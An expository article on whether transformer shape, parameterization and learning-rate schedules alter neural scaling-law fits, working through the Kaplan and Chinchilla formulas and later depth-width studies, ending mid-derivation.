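# Whether model shape and learning-rate schedule change neural scaling-law fits

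## What a scaling-law fit measures, and what it means for a setting not to matter

A neural scaling law describes how a neural network's error changes with the size of the network, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers train many small models, fit a simple formula to their final errors, and use the formula to predict the errors of larger models before training them. Developers of large language models use these predictions to decide how big the next model should be and how much text to train it on, since they can usually afford to train the largest one only once.

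Every model in the fit also has settings that the formula leaves out, such as its number of layers or how its learning rate falls during training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that such settings make little difference. If that is right, a researcher can pick any sensible values and trust the curve, which would otherwise depend partly on the values picked. But "little difference" can refer to several features of the curve, and a setting can change one without changing another.

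### Loss, size, data and compute

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss, L, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model with a loss of 2 nats typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5 percent.

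N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute in floating-point operations. For the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, C is roughly 6ND, because each parameter requires about two operations per token to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. With a fixed compute budget, a larger model must therefore be trained on fewer tokens.

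Kaplan and colleagues defined N as the number of non-embedding parameters, which excludes the tables that turn tokens into vectors, whereas later work often uses the total. The tables hold a large share of a small model's parameters, but that share becomes small as models grow.

The simplest scaling law is a power law. For models with ample data, Kaplan and colleagues fitted L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 0.95. On log-log axes, the power law is a straight line, with log L falling by 0.076 for each unit increase in log N. The exponent sets the steepness of the line. The prefactor, which is the constant multiplying the power law, changes the line's height but not its steepness.

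### The Chinchilla formula

Most current work starts from a slightly richer formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A/N^alpha + B/D^beta

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, alpha = 0.34 and beta = 0.28. The formula takes its usual name from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that they then trained to test their conclusions.

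E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become and should correspond to the unpredictability of the text itself. The parameter term, A/N^alpha, is the loss added by having a finite model, and the data term, B/D^beta, is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens.

The published exponents are rounded. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the more precise values of 0.3392 for alpha and 0.2849 for beta in the original paper's source files. Rounding beta to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. With the precise values, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.36 + 0.48, or 2.53 nats. The constant term, 1.69, is two thirds of that loss and does not shrink with a larger model or more data.

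Chinchilla's alpha of 0.34 is compatible with Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 because it describes only the parameter term, whereas Kaplan's describes the whole loss, with no E subtracted. The parameter term shrinks by 21 percent with each doubling of N.

### Three ways to find the best model size

Each compute budget C has a model size, N_opt, that gives the lowest loss. Researchers usually describe its growth with a power law, N_opt ∝ C^a, where a is the allocation exponent. If a is 0.5, increasing the budget 100 times calls for a model 10 times as large and 10 times as much data. If a is 0.73, the value that Kaplan and colleagues reported, the same increase calls for a model about 29 times as large and less than 4 times as much data.

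Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent a in three ways, one of which uses the lower envelope of training curves. They trained each model size for four lengths, plotted loss against compute for all the runs, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute budgets. They then fitted a power law to those sizes, which gave a = 0.50.

Another method uses equal-compute curves. Models of various sizes are trained at each of nine compute budgets between 6×10^18 and 3×10^21 operations, with larger models given fewer tokens. At each budget, loss plotted against the log of model size N forms a valley, and the lowest point of a parabola fitted to it gives the best size. A power law fitted to the nine best sizes as a function of compute has exponent a = 0.49.

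The remaining method, the parametric fit, uses an optimizer to search for the five numbers E, A, B, alpha and beta that best match all final losses at once. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the allocation exponent algebraically from the fitted values and reported 0.46.

The choice of fitting method affects the result. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that the valleys are not true parabolas, so the fitted minimum is slightly off whenever alpha and beta differ. On noise-free synthetic data with well-centred samples, the error is the same factor at every budget, so the exponent *a* is correct but the recommended sizes are off by a constant factor. Real experiments are noisier and their samples less well centred. On the published runs for Meta's Llama 3 models, the parabola method gave a recommended token count about 60 percent higher than a parametric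 fit to the same data.

In Chinchilla's parametric fit, the optimizer stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published figure, refitted them, and obtained alpha = 0.348, beta = 0.366 and a = 0.513, in line with the other two methods. Even when the optimizer runs to the end, the data may not determine the fit, because quite different curves can match the same runs almost equally well. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of runs from the literature and collected every fit they could find that matched the data at least as well as the standard procedure's fit. Within each set, the compute these fits implied for reaching a given loss beyond the training range differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Readers often cannot check how a fit was made, because over half of the scaling-law papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025)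 give little or no information on the fitting procedure.

### Where the allocation exponent comes from

The link between the loss formula and the allocation exponent takes a few lines. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, write it out in full. Since C = 6ND, a fixed budget forces D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves a loss that depends on N alone:

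L = E + A N^(−alpha) + B (C/6)^(−beta) N^beta

A larger N shrinks the second term and swells the third. Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best balance:

alpha × A/N^alpha = beta × B/D^beta

At the optimum, then, the parameter term times its exponent equals the data term times its exponent. Replacing D by C/(6N) once more and solving for N gives

N_opt = (alpha A / (beta B))^(1/(alpha+beta)) × (C/6)^(beta/(alpha+beta))

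so that a = beta/(alpha+beta). With the precise Chinchilla exponents this is 0.2849/0.6241, or 0.457.

A and B appear only in the constant in front, so changing them scales every optimal model size by the same factor and leaves the exponent a unchanged. That exponent depends only on the ratio of beta to alpha. A steeper parameter term (larger alpha) lowers a, because the loss from having too few parameters then falls faster as models grow, and more of each new budget should go to data.

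### Shape, schedule and parameterization

The settings fall into three groups. The first is shape, which is how a network divides a fixed number of parameters among its parts. A transformer's depth is the number of layers in its stack, and its width is the dimension of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and updates. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In the standard design, the parameter count N is about 12 × depth × width², so doubling the width and quartering the depth keeps N the same but raises the aspect ratio, width divided by depth, eightfold.

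The learning rate controls how much the optimizer, the algorithm that trains the network, changes the parameters at each step. A learning-rate schedule sets how that rate varies during a run. Most schedules start with a warmup, which raises the rate from near zero to a peak, and finish with a decay. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps and then a cosine decay, which follows half a cosine wave down to zero. Some newer schedules hold the rate constant for most of the run and lower it only in a short final cooldown. A schedule is matched when its decay ends where the run ends. A loss measured halfway through a long decay is unmatched, and it is usually higher than it would have been if the decay had finished by then.

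Parameterization is the rule for choosing initial weights and learning rates as networks grow wider or deeper. It matters because one learning rate rarely suits all sizes. Kaplan and colleagues lowered theirs with the logarithm of N, from about 0.0010 at 10 million parameters to about 0.00035 at 1 billion, and said the formula could probably be improved.

### The 2020 claim and its limits

On shape, Kaplan and colleagues wrote, "Within reasonable limits, performance depends very weakly on other architectural hyperparameters". This statement applies when the number of non-embedding parameters, N, is fixed. In their experiments at fixed N, the loss varied by a few percent over a wide range of shapes, but networks with fewer than two layers or extreme ratios of depth to width departed from the common trend. They also stated more broadly that the scaling relations themselves depend very weakly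 on shape. A comparison at one size cannot establish this, because it concerns the whole curve.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that "results at convergence were largely independent of learning rate schedule". An appendix adds that the learning rates summed over the run must be large enough, and that the schedule needs a warmup and a final decay to nearly zero. The finding applies only to converged runs, but by the paper's own analysis, the most efficient use of a compute budget is to stop training when the loss is still about 10 percent above its converged value. The finding therefore doesn't cover the runs that determine the best allocation of compute.

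The paper's caveats support the same conclusion. The paper did not test higher learning rates on runs that stopped before convergence, and it acknowledges that a setting left untuned, such as the initialization scale or momentum, might have an important effect on scaling.

### What "insensitive" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a setting is insensitive if changing it barely changes the loss of a model of a given size. Even a few percent of the loss is worth gaining, though, because a model would need many more parameters to make up for it. For the model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, 3 percent of the loss is 0.076 nats, about a fifth of the whole parameter term. Making up for that with size alone would take some 75 percent more parameters, or nearly 50 percent more by Kaplan's formula, which has no irreducible part.

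A setting can also have little effect on the exponents, even if it changes the loss a good deal, as long as the loss changes by the same proportion at every scale. A researcher who wants to know how fast models improve with size needs only this kind of insensitivity.

The allocation, the recommended split of compute between N and D, depends on both the exponents and the prefactors. If a setting raises alpha and beta by the same percentage, both loss curves steepen, but a, the exponent for how optimal model size grows with compute, does not change. If a setting changes only A, a still does not change, but the recommended size at each budget does. "The allocation did not change" may therefore refer to the rate at which the optimal size grows or to the size itself.

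### Constant and scale-dependent penalties

If a poor choice of shape makes the parameter term 5 percent larger at every model size, A becomes 1.05A and both exponents stay the same. By the formula for N_opt, the optimal model size then rises by a factor of 1.05^(1/0.624), or about 1.08, at every compute budget, with correspondingly less data, and a remains 0.457. Ignoring this shift would require little extra compute, because loss changes slowly near the optimal size. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that models between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size need at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

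Suppose instead that the choice raises the parameter term by 20 percent at 10 million parameters and by only 2 percent at 1 billion, with the increase fading as a power law in between. Because the increase is larger for small models, the fitted line is steeper, by ln(1.20/1.02)/ln(100), or 0.035. The fitted alpha rises from 0.339 to about 0.374, and a falls from 0.457 to 0.432. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the fitted optimal model size then grows about 20-fold instead of 23-fold.

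The tilted line also gives wrong predictions beyond the data. Because the worse setting handicaps the small models, extending the line to larger models makes their predicted loss too low. The line crosses the one for the better setting at about 1.75 billion parameters, and above that size it predicts that the worse setting gives the lower loss.

The same algebra applies to the data term, which an unmatched learning-rate schedule would distort. Extra loss mainly on short runs raises beta, and therefore a. Kaplan's 0.73 is likewise higher than the Chinchilla values, and Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the gap partly to schedules.

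| Effect of the setting | alpha | beta | a | Optimal model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.457 | Baseline |
| Every run 0.05 nats worse | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.457 | Unchanged; only E rises |
| Parameter term 5% worse at every size | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.457 | 8% larger at every budget |
| Parameter term 20% worse at 10M parameters, 2% at 1B | 0.374 | 0.285 | 0.432 | 30% larger at 6×10^18 operations, 7% smaller at 6×10^24 |
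| Data term 20% worse at 1B tokens, 2% at 100B | 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.486 | 31% smaller at 6×10^18 operations, 3% larger at 6×10^24 |

A setting changes the fitted exponent only if its penalty, as a fraction of the relevant loss term, varies with scale. In the 5 percent case that fraction is constant, but the raw gap falls from 0.086 nats at 10 million parameters to 0.018 at 1 billion. On a plot of loss, the setting would seem to matter less as models grow, even though the exponent is unchanged.

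Schaeffer and colleagues tested this algebra on the Chinchilla runs. They changed the parameter counts and left the losses alone, which has much the same effect as changing the losses, since a 5 percent penalty on the parameter term is equivalent to having 13 percent fewer parameters. When they multiplied all counts by a common factor, alpha barely moved and A absorbed the error. When they added or subtracted a constant of up to 40 million parameters, alpha ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. Forty million is nearly the full size of the smallest Chinchilla model but a negligible fraction of the largest, so the distortion depended strongly on scale. These results confirm how the fit responds to each kind of error, but only training runs can show which kind real shapes and schedules produce. Those runs must cover more than one model size, because a comparison at a single size can't show how the effect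 changes with scale.

A tilt as small as the one in the example is hard to detect. It shifts a from 0.457 to 0.432, a difference of 0.025, which is not much larger than the standard error of 0.018 that Besiroglu and colleagues obtained in their refit of 240 runs. Their correction of the optimizer moved a by about 0.056, more than twice as far, without changing any model's shape or schedule. A finding of "no change in the exponent" therefore rules out only changes larger than the fit's error, and in many published fits that error is large enough to hide a penalty of the size in the example.

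## Experiments that vary model shape at a fixed size

Researchers can test the effect of shape directly by training models with the same number of parameters but different shapes and comparing their final losses. Such tests began with language models in 2020 and have since covered images, mathematics and several rules for setting learning rates. Most find that a wide range of shapes give almost the same loss, but they disagree on which shape is best and whether the best shape changes as models grow. If it does change, a family of models that keeps one shape will be closer to the best shape at some sizes than at others, which can change the slope of a fitted curve.

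### The 2020 sweeps

Kaplan and colleagues changed one proportion at a time. The number of attention heads was the easiest to vary, because a layer can split its attention into more and narrower heads without gaining parameters. When they varied the depth or the feed-forward dimension (the size of the intermediate layer in each feed-forward block), they also adjusted the width to keep the parameter count N about the same. N still differed slightly between shapes, so they compared each loss with the value their fitted curve gave for that exact N.

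"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" found that the loss changed by only a few percent while the aspect ratio (width divided by number of layers) varied by a factor of 40. It compares two models with roughly 1.4 billion parameters each. One has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the shape of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-2, which gives an aspect ratio of 33. The other has 6 layers and a width of 4,288, which gives an aspect ratio of 715. The six-layer model's loss was within 3 percent of the 48-layer model's.

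Whether a 3 percent gap in loss is "weak" depends on the comparison. It is small next to the effect of size in a study whose models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, but closing it would add substantially to the cost of a large training run. By Kaplan et al.'s power law for model size, a 3 percent gap is equivalent to 48 percent more parameters, or about 600 million more for the six-layer model. Even a 1 percent gap is equivalent to 14 percent more. Their fit of loss against well-allocated compute has an exponent of only 0.050, so closing a 3 percent gap takes about 80 percent more compute.

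The 3 percent gap, about 0.07 nats, is also larger than the variation between random seeds. Kaplan and colleagues put that variation at about 0.02 nats, a little under 1 percent of the loss at this size. Differences between two moderate shapes are often smaller than the seed variation, so one run of each isn't enough to rank them.

These comparisons concern the loss at a given size, but a plot by Kaplan and colleagues gives evidence about the exponent. They plotted loss against N separately for models of different depths, and the curves fell on a single trend. When the number of layers is fixed, models get wider relative to their depth as they grow, so the single trend suggests that the changing aspect ratio hardly altered the slope. The curves agreed only when N excluded the embedding tables; with total parameters, depth seemed to matter a lot. The tables grow with width but not depth. A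 model with 2 layers and a width of 128 has about 0.4 million non-embedding parameters and 6.4 million in its token table.

The fits exclude one-layer models because going from one layer to two made a visible lump in the curve of loss against compute. According to the appendix, including them changed the fitted values only slightly, so the exclusion did not produce the result.

A more serious weakness is that Kaplan's learning-rate formula depends only on N, so a billion-parameter network with 207 layers and a width of 768 got about the same rate as the six-layer one. Kaplan and colleagues remarked that the best rate might depend on width. If it depends on depth too, their sweeps mixed the effect of shape with the effect of a badly chosen learning rate.

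### The best shape depends on the data

Later in 2020, much the same group trained transformers to predict images, video, paired images and captions, and computer-generated math problems, one token at a time (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*). The best aspect ratio depended on the kind of data, and was about 5 for images and math, compared with about 100 for language. At equal N, a ratio 20 times smaller means a network about 7 times deeper and less than half as wide.

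Some of that difference comes from the image models' layers, which had narrower attention and feed-forward parts, with a quarter of the usual parameters for a given width. Their ratios are therefore not strictly comparable with those of language models. But the math models in the aspect-ratio test had layers of the same proportions as the language models, and they also did best at a ratio near 5.

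Henighan and colleagues used a width-to-depth ratio of about 10 for their main runs on images, video and math. The exponents they fitted for loss against model size varied widely even though the shape did not. With an irreducible loss subtracted, the exponents were 0.24, 0.22 and 0.13 for images of 8×8, 16×16 and 32×32 pixels. The allocation exponent *a*, by contrast, stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 for every kind of data, including language, where the models were much wider. This evidence is indirect, because data and shape changed together and the estimates use the same method as Kaplan's 0.73. Still, the data had a large effect on the loss exponent at a constant shape, and the results give no evidence that shape has a comparable effect.

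Small studies in other fields mostly match the 2020 pattern. *Scaling Law of Large Sequential Recommendation Models* (2023) reports that loss changed very little between aspect ratios of 2 and 128 in a 1.57-million-parameter model that predicts users' next choices. In *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025), models with 100,000 parameters and between 1 and 10 layers reached similar training losses, although the shallow ones ran much faster. Task scores are less regular than losses. *Falcon Perception* (2026) compared five shapes of a vision-language model at about 300 million parameters, and the 54-layer version scored below both the 42-layer and 72-layer versions. Run-to-run variation may account for some of that dip, since no smooth law of depth would predict it.

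### A power law for each dimension in vision models

The sweeps described so far ask what a given shape costs. Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Getting ViT in Shape*, asked how the best shape should change as the compute budget grows. They worked with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process the patches as tokens. For width, depth and feed-forward size separately, they fitted the error as

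f(x, t) = p x^(−u) + (q x^v + r) t^(−c) + e

where x is the dimension in question, t is the training compute and the other letters are fitted constants. The first term is the error from having too small a dimension. The second is the error from stopping too early. It falls with compute but rises with x, because each example costs more in a bigger network and the budget covers fewer of them. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best value:

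x* = (p u t^c / (q v))^(1/(u+v))

The best value of each dimension therefore grows as t^s, where s = c/(u+v). This is the same trade-off as in the Chinchilla allocation, applied to one dimension at a time.

To find the exponents, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues started from a large model with a width of 1,968, 40 layers and a feed-forward size of 6,144, and shrank one dimension at a time while keeping the others large enough not to limit the result. A separate grid of small models gave them a good starting shape. The procedure took 115 runs. The exponents were about 0.22 for width, 0.45 for depth and 0.6 for feed-forward size. Depth should thus grow faster than width as compute budgets rise, which lowers the best aspect ratio. When they repeated the analysis on image captioning and question answering, the best small shape differed, but the exponents were nearly the same (0.25, 0.49 and 0.62).

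SoViT-400m/14 was designed for the compute budget of ViT-g/14, an existing vision transformer with about 1 billion parameters. It has 428 million parameters, a width of 1,152 and 27 layers. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a standard image-classification benchmark, it reached 90.3 percent accuracy, against 90.2 percent for the larger model, and it needs less than half the compute to classify an image. On panoptic segmentation, which labels every pixel, it scored 43.7 points against the larger model's 44.8.

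Shape accounts for only part of this saving. SoViT-400m/14 is also smaller than ViT-g/14 and was trained on 40 billion examples rather than 16 billion, so much of the gain may come from a better split between parameters and data. A smaller experiment, at the compute budget of ViT-B/14, separates the effects of shape and size. A redesigned model with 150 million parameters raised accuracy from 76.6 to 78.5 percent. A third model with the old shape and the new size scored in between, so the new shape improved accuracy beyond the gain from changing the size.

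The result is compatible with the 2020 claim about language models. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured accuracy on downstream tasks rather than pretraining loss, and they accept that shape has little effect on a language model's loss. Pretraining loss does not always predict downstream performance in language models either. Tay and colleagues found in 2021 that deep, narrow models did better after fine-tuning than expected from their pretraining losses.

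### Whether the good range depends on the parameterization

Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a 128-layer network makes 64 times as many additions as a 2-layer one. A learning rate that suits the shallow network can therefore change the stream far too much in the deep one. In that case, a sweep over depth with a single learning rate compares well-tuned shallow models with badly tuned deep ones.

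Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, examined this with four parameterizations. The standard one leaves the base settings unchanged. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, rescales initial weights and learning rates so that one base learning rate works at every width. The other two also correct for depth by multiplying each layer's output by 1/√depth or 1/depth and adjusting the remaining settings to match. Dey and colleagues call the 1/depth version CompleteP.

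In models with 2 to 128 layers trained on 300 million tokens, the best learning rate and initialization scale stayed the same across depths only under CompleteP. The proposed explanation concerns how much each layer can learn. When a block contains two weight matrices, a training step changes its output partly in proportion to each matrix's change and partly through the product of the two changes. Under the 1/√depth rule, the product's share of the output change shrinks as 1/√depth, so the blocks of a very deep network behave almost as if they were linear in their weights. CompleteP's 1/depth rule keeps that share constant.

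The CompleteP shape study used models with about 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, the sizes in Kaplan's sweep, and tested 7 to 10 shapes at each size. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, whereas Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text. The best aspect ratio was the same under μP and CompleteP, but CompleteP's correction for depth widened the range of ratios with near-optimal loss. At 1.5 billion parameters, μP models stayed within 1 percent of the best loss down to a ratio of 38.7, and CompleteP models down to 11.8. Compared with μP, CompleteP also saved 11.8 percent of compute at the best shape and 34.4 percent with 179 layers.

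The losses that Dey and colleagues report for the best and the deepest shapes show how the penalty for extreme depth changes with size:

| Non-embedding parameters | Tokens per parameter | Width × layers | Loss, μP | Loss, CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 200 | 512 × 16 | 2.867 | 2.859 |
| 50M | 200 | 256 × 63 | 2.973 | 2.950 |
| 300M | 200 | 1,024 × 24 | 2.451 | 2.443 |
| 300M | 200 | 448 × 125 | 2.537 | 2.497 |
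| 1.5B | 20 | 1,984 × 32 | 2.302 | 2.286 |
| 1.5B | 20 | 832 × 179 | 2.386 | 2.330 |

Under μP, the deepest shape raises the loss by about 3.6 percent at every size. Under CompleteP, the increase falls from 3.2 to 2.2 to 1.9 percent as models grow. The effect on the exponent depends on how fast this gap in loss shrinks relative to the parameter term. Between 50 million and 300 million parameters, the gap shrank to 59 percent of its initial value under CompleteP but only to 81 percent under μP. The parameter term in the Chinchilla fit would shrink to about 54 percent over the same range. Extreme depth therefore acts much like a larger prefactor under CompleteP, while under μP it would also flatten the curve and lower alpha. This comparison is rough because it uses only two model sizes and constants from a different training corpus, but it suggests that the same change of shape can leave the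 exponent nearly unchanged under one training rule and alter it under another.

Dey and colleagues conclude that Kaplan's sweep, which used the standard parameterization, put deep models at a disadvantage. They make a similar objection to *Gemstones* (2025), a later suite of models in many shapes. Their own comparison is also limited, because they tuned the learning rate and other settings on two-layer models and carried them over to every depth, as a laboratory would if tuning large models were impractical. The μP penalty therefore includes the loss from not retuning, and tuning at each depth would probably reduce it.

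### Recent laws for depth and width in language models

In Dey's study, the best width-to-depth ratio in the table rose with model size, from 32 to 43 to 62, which is the opposite of the trend in vision. In 2020, Levine and colleagues had predicted a shift toward relatively wider models at larger sizes, from a theory in which useful depth grows only with the logarithm of width.

In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) estimate from 30 models with 17 million to 7 billion parameters that the best depth grows as C^0.12 and the best width as C^0.34, where C is training compute. They find that extra layers raise the loss, even though they add parameters, once depth passes a critical value that grows as width^0.44. In their main example, a 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. The difference in size explains only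 about 0.01 nats of that gap.

These numbers should be treated with caution. Since N grows as depth × width², the two exponents together imply N ∝ C^0.80, so data would grow only as C^0.20. The 0.80 exponent is higher than Kaplan's 0.73 and well above the value near 0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. The penalty for extra depth is also surprisingly large. Doubling the depth raised the loss by 0.12 nats here, while going from 32 layers to 179 in Dey's 1.5-billion-parameter models raised it by 0.084 nats under μP and 0.044 under CompleteP. Fahim and Karim's models are larger, which may explain the difference, but a learning rate unsuited to 64 layers would produce the same pattern.

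*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) instead derives a best ratio that does not drift. In this account, the loss from limited model size has two parts, one proportional to 1/width and one proportional to 1/depth:

c_w/width + c_d/depth

Minimizing this sum with 12 × depth × width² held fixed gives a best aspect ratio of c_w/(2c_d), the same for every N. Width and depth then both grow as N^(1/3), and the loss term falls as N^(−1/3), very near Chinchilla's alpha of 0.339. The predicted ratio is close to the shapes of the Chinchilla, GPT-3, Pythia and Farseer model families. Dey and colleagues point out that many developers copied a ratio of about 100 from Kaplan's paper, which weakens this agreement as evidence. The law also fits the measured losses of the Farseer models, which is stronger evidence.

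If the formula is right, a family of models with a constant but wrong aspect ratio has the correct exponent and a larger prefactor. Doubling the ratio from its best value makes the parameter term about 6 percent larger at every size, and halving it makes the term 5 percent larger. The formula seems to overestimate the penalty at extreme aspect ratios. With Chinchilla's constants, it would predict a penalty of roughly 0.2 nats for Dey's 179-layer models, more than twice the measured penalty even under μP.

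Two papers from the autumn of 2026 report that the preferred shape depends on how layers connect to the residual stream. *DepthBench* (2026) compares several connection designs across aspect ratios at 400 million total parameters, and again at 300 million parameters excluding the embedding tables. The second comparison is necessary because narrower models have smaller embedding tables. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and separate input and output tables, a model of width 1,024 has about 100 million parameters in its embedding tables, and a model of width 512 has about half that. At equal total size, the narrower, deeper model has more parameters left for its layers, so a test that ignores this difference favors deeper models.

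*Depth Memory* (2026) ran a new residual design, LDM, through the same tests at 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters. At the smaller size, LDM did best with moderate ratios. At the larger size, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) kept falling as the network got deeper, whereas a rival design, HC, no longer gained from depth. The direction of the drift therefore differed between architectures. However, all designs used the same learning rate at 1.6 billion parameters, so tuning could explain part of the difference.

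| Source | Models | How the best aspect ratio changes with scale |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Language | Roughly constant, near 100 |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Vision | Falls: width grows as C^0.22, depth as C^0.45 |
| Dey and colleagues | Language | Rises from 32 at 50M parameters to 62 at 1.5B |
| Fahim and Karim | Language | Rises: width grows as C^0.34, depth as C^0.12 |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | Language | Constant, set by two fitted coefficients |
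| *Depth Memory* | Language, LDM design | Falls between 400M and 1.6B parameters |

Even if the best ratio does drift with model size, the effect on a scaling fit can be small. By Dey's figures, a researcher who gives every model a ratio of 62 would shape the 1.5-billion-parameter model well but give the 50-million-parameter model about twice the ratio it should have. If the small model has the 6 percent penalty from the width-and-depth formula, and the penalty shrinks to zero at the large end, the fitted alpha rises by about 0.017 and the allocation exponent *a* falls from 0.457 to 0.445. That shift is smaller than the standard error of 0.018 in Besiroglu's refit of the Chinchilla runs. Drifts as fast as Fahim and Karim's, or sets of models that span many more orders of magnitude, would have a larger effect.

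### Changes of architecture

A weak effect from changing a network's proportions does not show that replacing its parts, or changing how it applies them, would also have a weak effect. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers did, but were worse on later ones. Kaplan and colleagues also tested recurrent transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. These did slightly better than standard transformers with the same number of parameters, but slightly worse for the same amount of compute.

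Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* that a new architecture can change the exponent of the curve relating loss to compute. The usual view, which they trace to several papers including a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues, has been that new architectures change only the constant. Chen and colleagues trained families of models at budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 operations and fitted loss against compute for each family. They also calculated each family's compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute a standard transformer needs to reach the same loss. The multiplier rises with the budget if a family has a better exponent and stays flat if it has only a better constant.

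One change is a boundary operator, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size at a few points in the network and adds back the output of the first group of layers. It adds almost no overhead, and with it the multiplier rose from 1.12 to 1.25 over the hundredfold range of compute. Another change is model growth, in which training starts with a shallower network and copies a block of layers partway through. With growth and the operator together, the multiplier rose from 1.30 to 1.55. A model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the largest compute budget in the fits, had a loss 0.03 nats below the prediction.

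These are modest changes in the exponent. A multiplier that rises from 1.12 to 1.25 over two orders of magnitude corresponds to a compute exponent about 2.4 percent larger, and one that rises from 1.30 to 1.55 corresponds to an exponent about 4 percent larger. Their effect grows slowly with compute. Chen and colleagues project that growth with the operator would save a factor of 2.7 at 10^25 operations, the scale of a modern pretraining run.

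Recursion, in which successive passes share one set of weights, had a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues found that recursive models needed 6 to 8 percent more compute than models with separate weights for each pass, and the gap did not grow with scale. On fresh data, therefore, weight sharing changed only the constant in the scaling-law fit.

The study also contains one of the cleanest tests of ordinary shape. Most of its families keep the width at 128 times the nominal depth, but one plain transformer family has more layers at each width. For instance, it has 11 layers where the standard family has 8, which lowers the ratio to about 93. Its compute multiplier was 1.08 at every budget, and even deeper models brought no further gain. This result is compatible with Kaplan's finding, although Chen and colleagues present it as contrary. With Kaplan's compute exponent, 8 percent more compute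 lowers the loss by about 0.4 percent, well within the few percent that Kaplan and colleagues allowed for shape. Because the multiplier was the same at every budget, the change in shape did not affect the exponent, at least over this narrow range of ratios.

The larger effects depended on tuning and on how the models were scaled. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate training recipe for each architecture. When they gave the models with the boundary operator the standard transformer's recipe instead, the advantage in the exponent disappeared. The operator improved the constant but not the exponent when they increased only the width and kept the depth fixed.

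## Experiments that vary the learning-rate schedule

In the two founding papers on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues found that the choice of learning-rate schedule hardly mattered, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that a poorly matched schedule clearly raised the loss. Both findings can be right because the two experiments varied different things.

### Many schedules on one small model

Kaplan and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model under many schedules, including cosine decay, linear decay, and curves that fell faster or more slowly. The differences between schedules looked like statistical noise. Repeated runs of this model varied by about 0.05 nats, more than the 0.02 nats the paper reports elsewhere. They concluded that the choice of schedule was "mostly irrelevant" provided that the summed learning rate was large enough and the schedule included a warmup and ended close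 to zero.

The plotted comparison doesn't test the last condition, because none of its schedules reached zero. Kaplan and colleagues left out decay to zero because they had already found that it tends to give "a fixed improvement close to the end of training". If the improvement is the same for every schedule, omitting it doesn't affect their ranking. The experiment is therefore evidence that the path of the decay matters little, but not that a run can do without the final drop.

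The noise also limits what the experiment could detect. If 0.05 nats is a standard deviation, a researcher would need about 22 runs of each schedule for a true gap of 0.03 nats to equal two standard errors. Later experiments are much less noisy. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, trained a 25-million-parameter model with three random seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.001 nats, which is small enough to make a gap of 0.02 nats easy to detect.

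The test model was also very small for the length of its training. Kaplan and colleagues' default run covers about 131 billion tokens. If the test runs were that long, the model was trained on more than 40,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in a compute-optimal run. This may matter because, according to the paper's caveats, the best learning rate depends on the target loss. A run close to convergence may need a smaller rate to avoid diverging, whereas a short run may tolerate a larger one. The paper did not test those larger rates, so its result provides little evidence about which schedules work best for short runs.

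### What a loss gap is worth in tokens

A gap that disappears in noise of 0.05 nats can still be expensive. The Chinchilla formula gives a way to price it. To lower the loss by g with data alone, a researcher must raise the number of tokens from D to D′ so that the data term shrinks by g:

B/D′^beta = B/D^beta − g

Solving for the ratio gives

D′/D = (1 − g D^beta/B)^(−1/beta)

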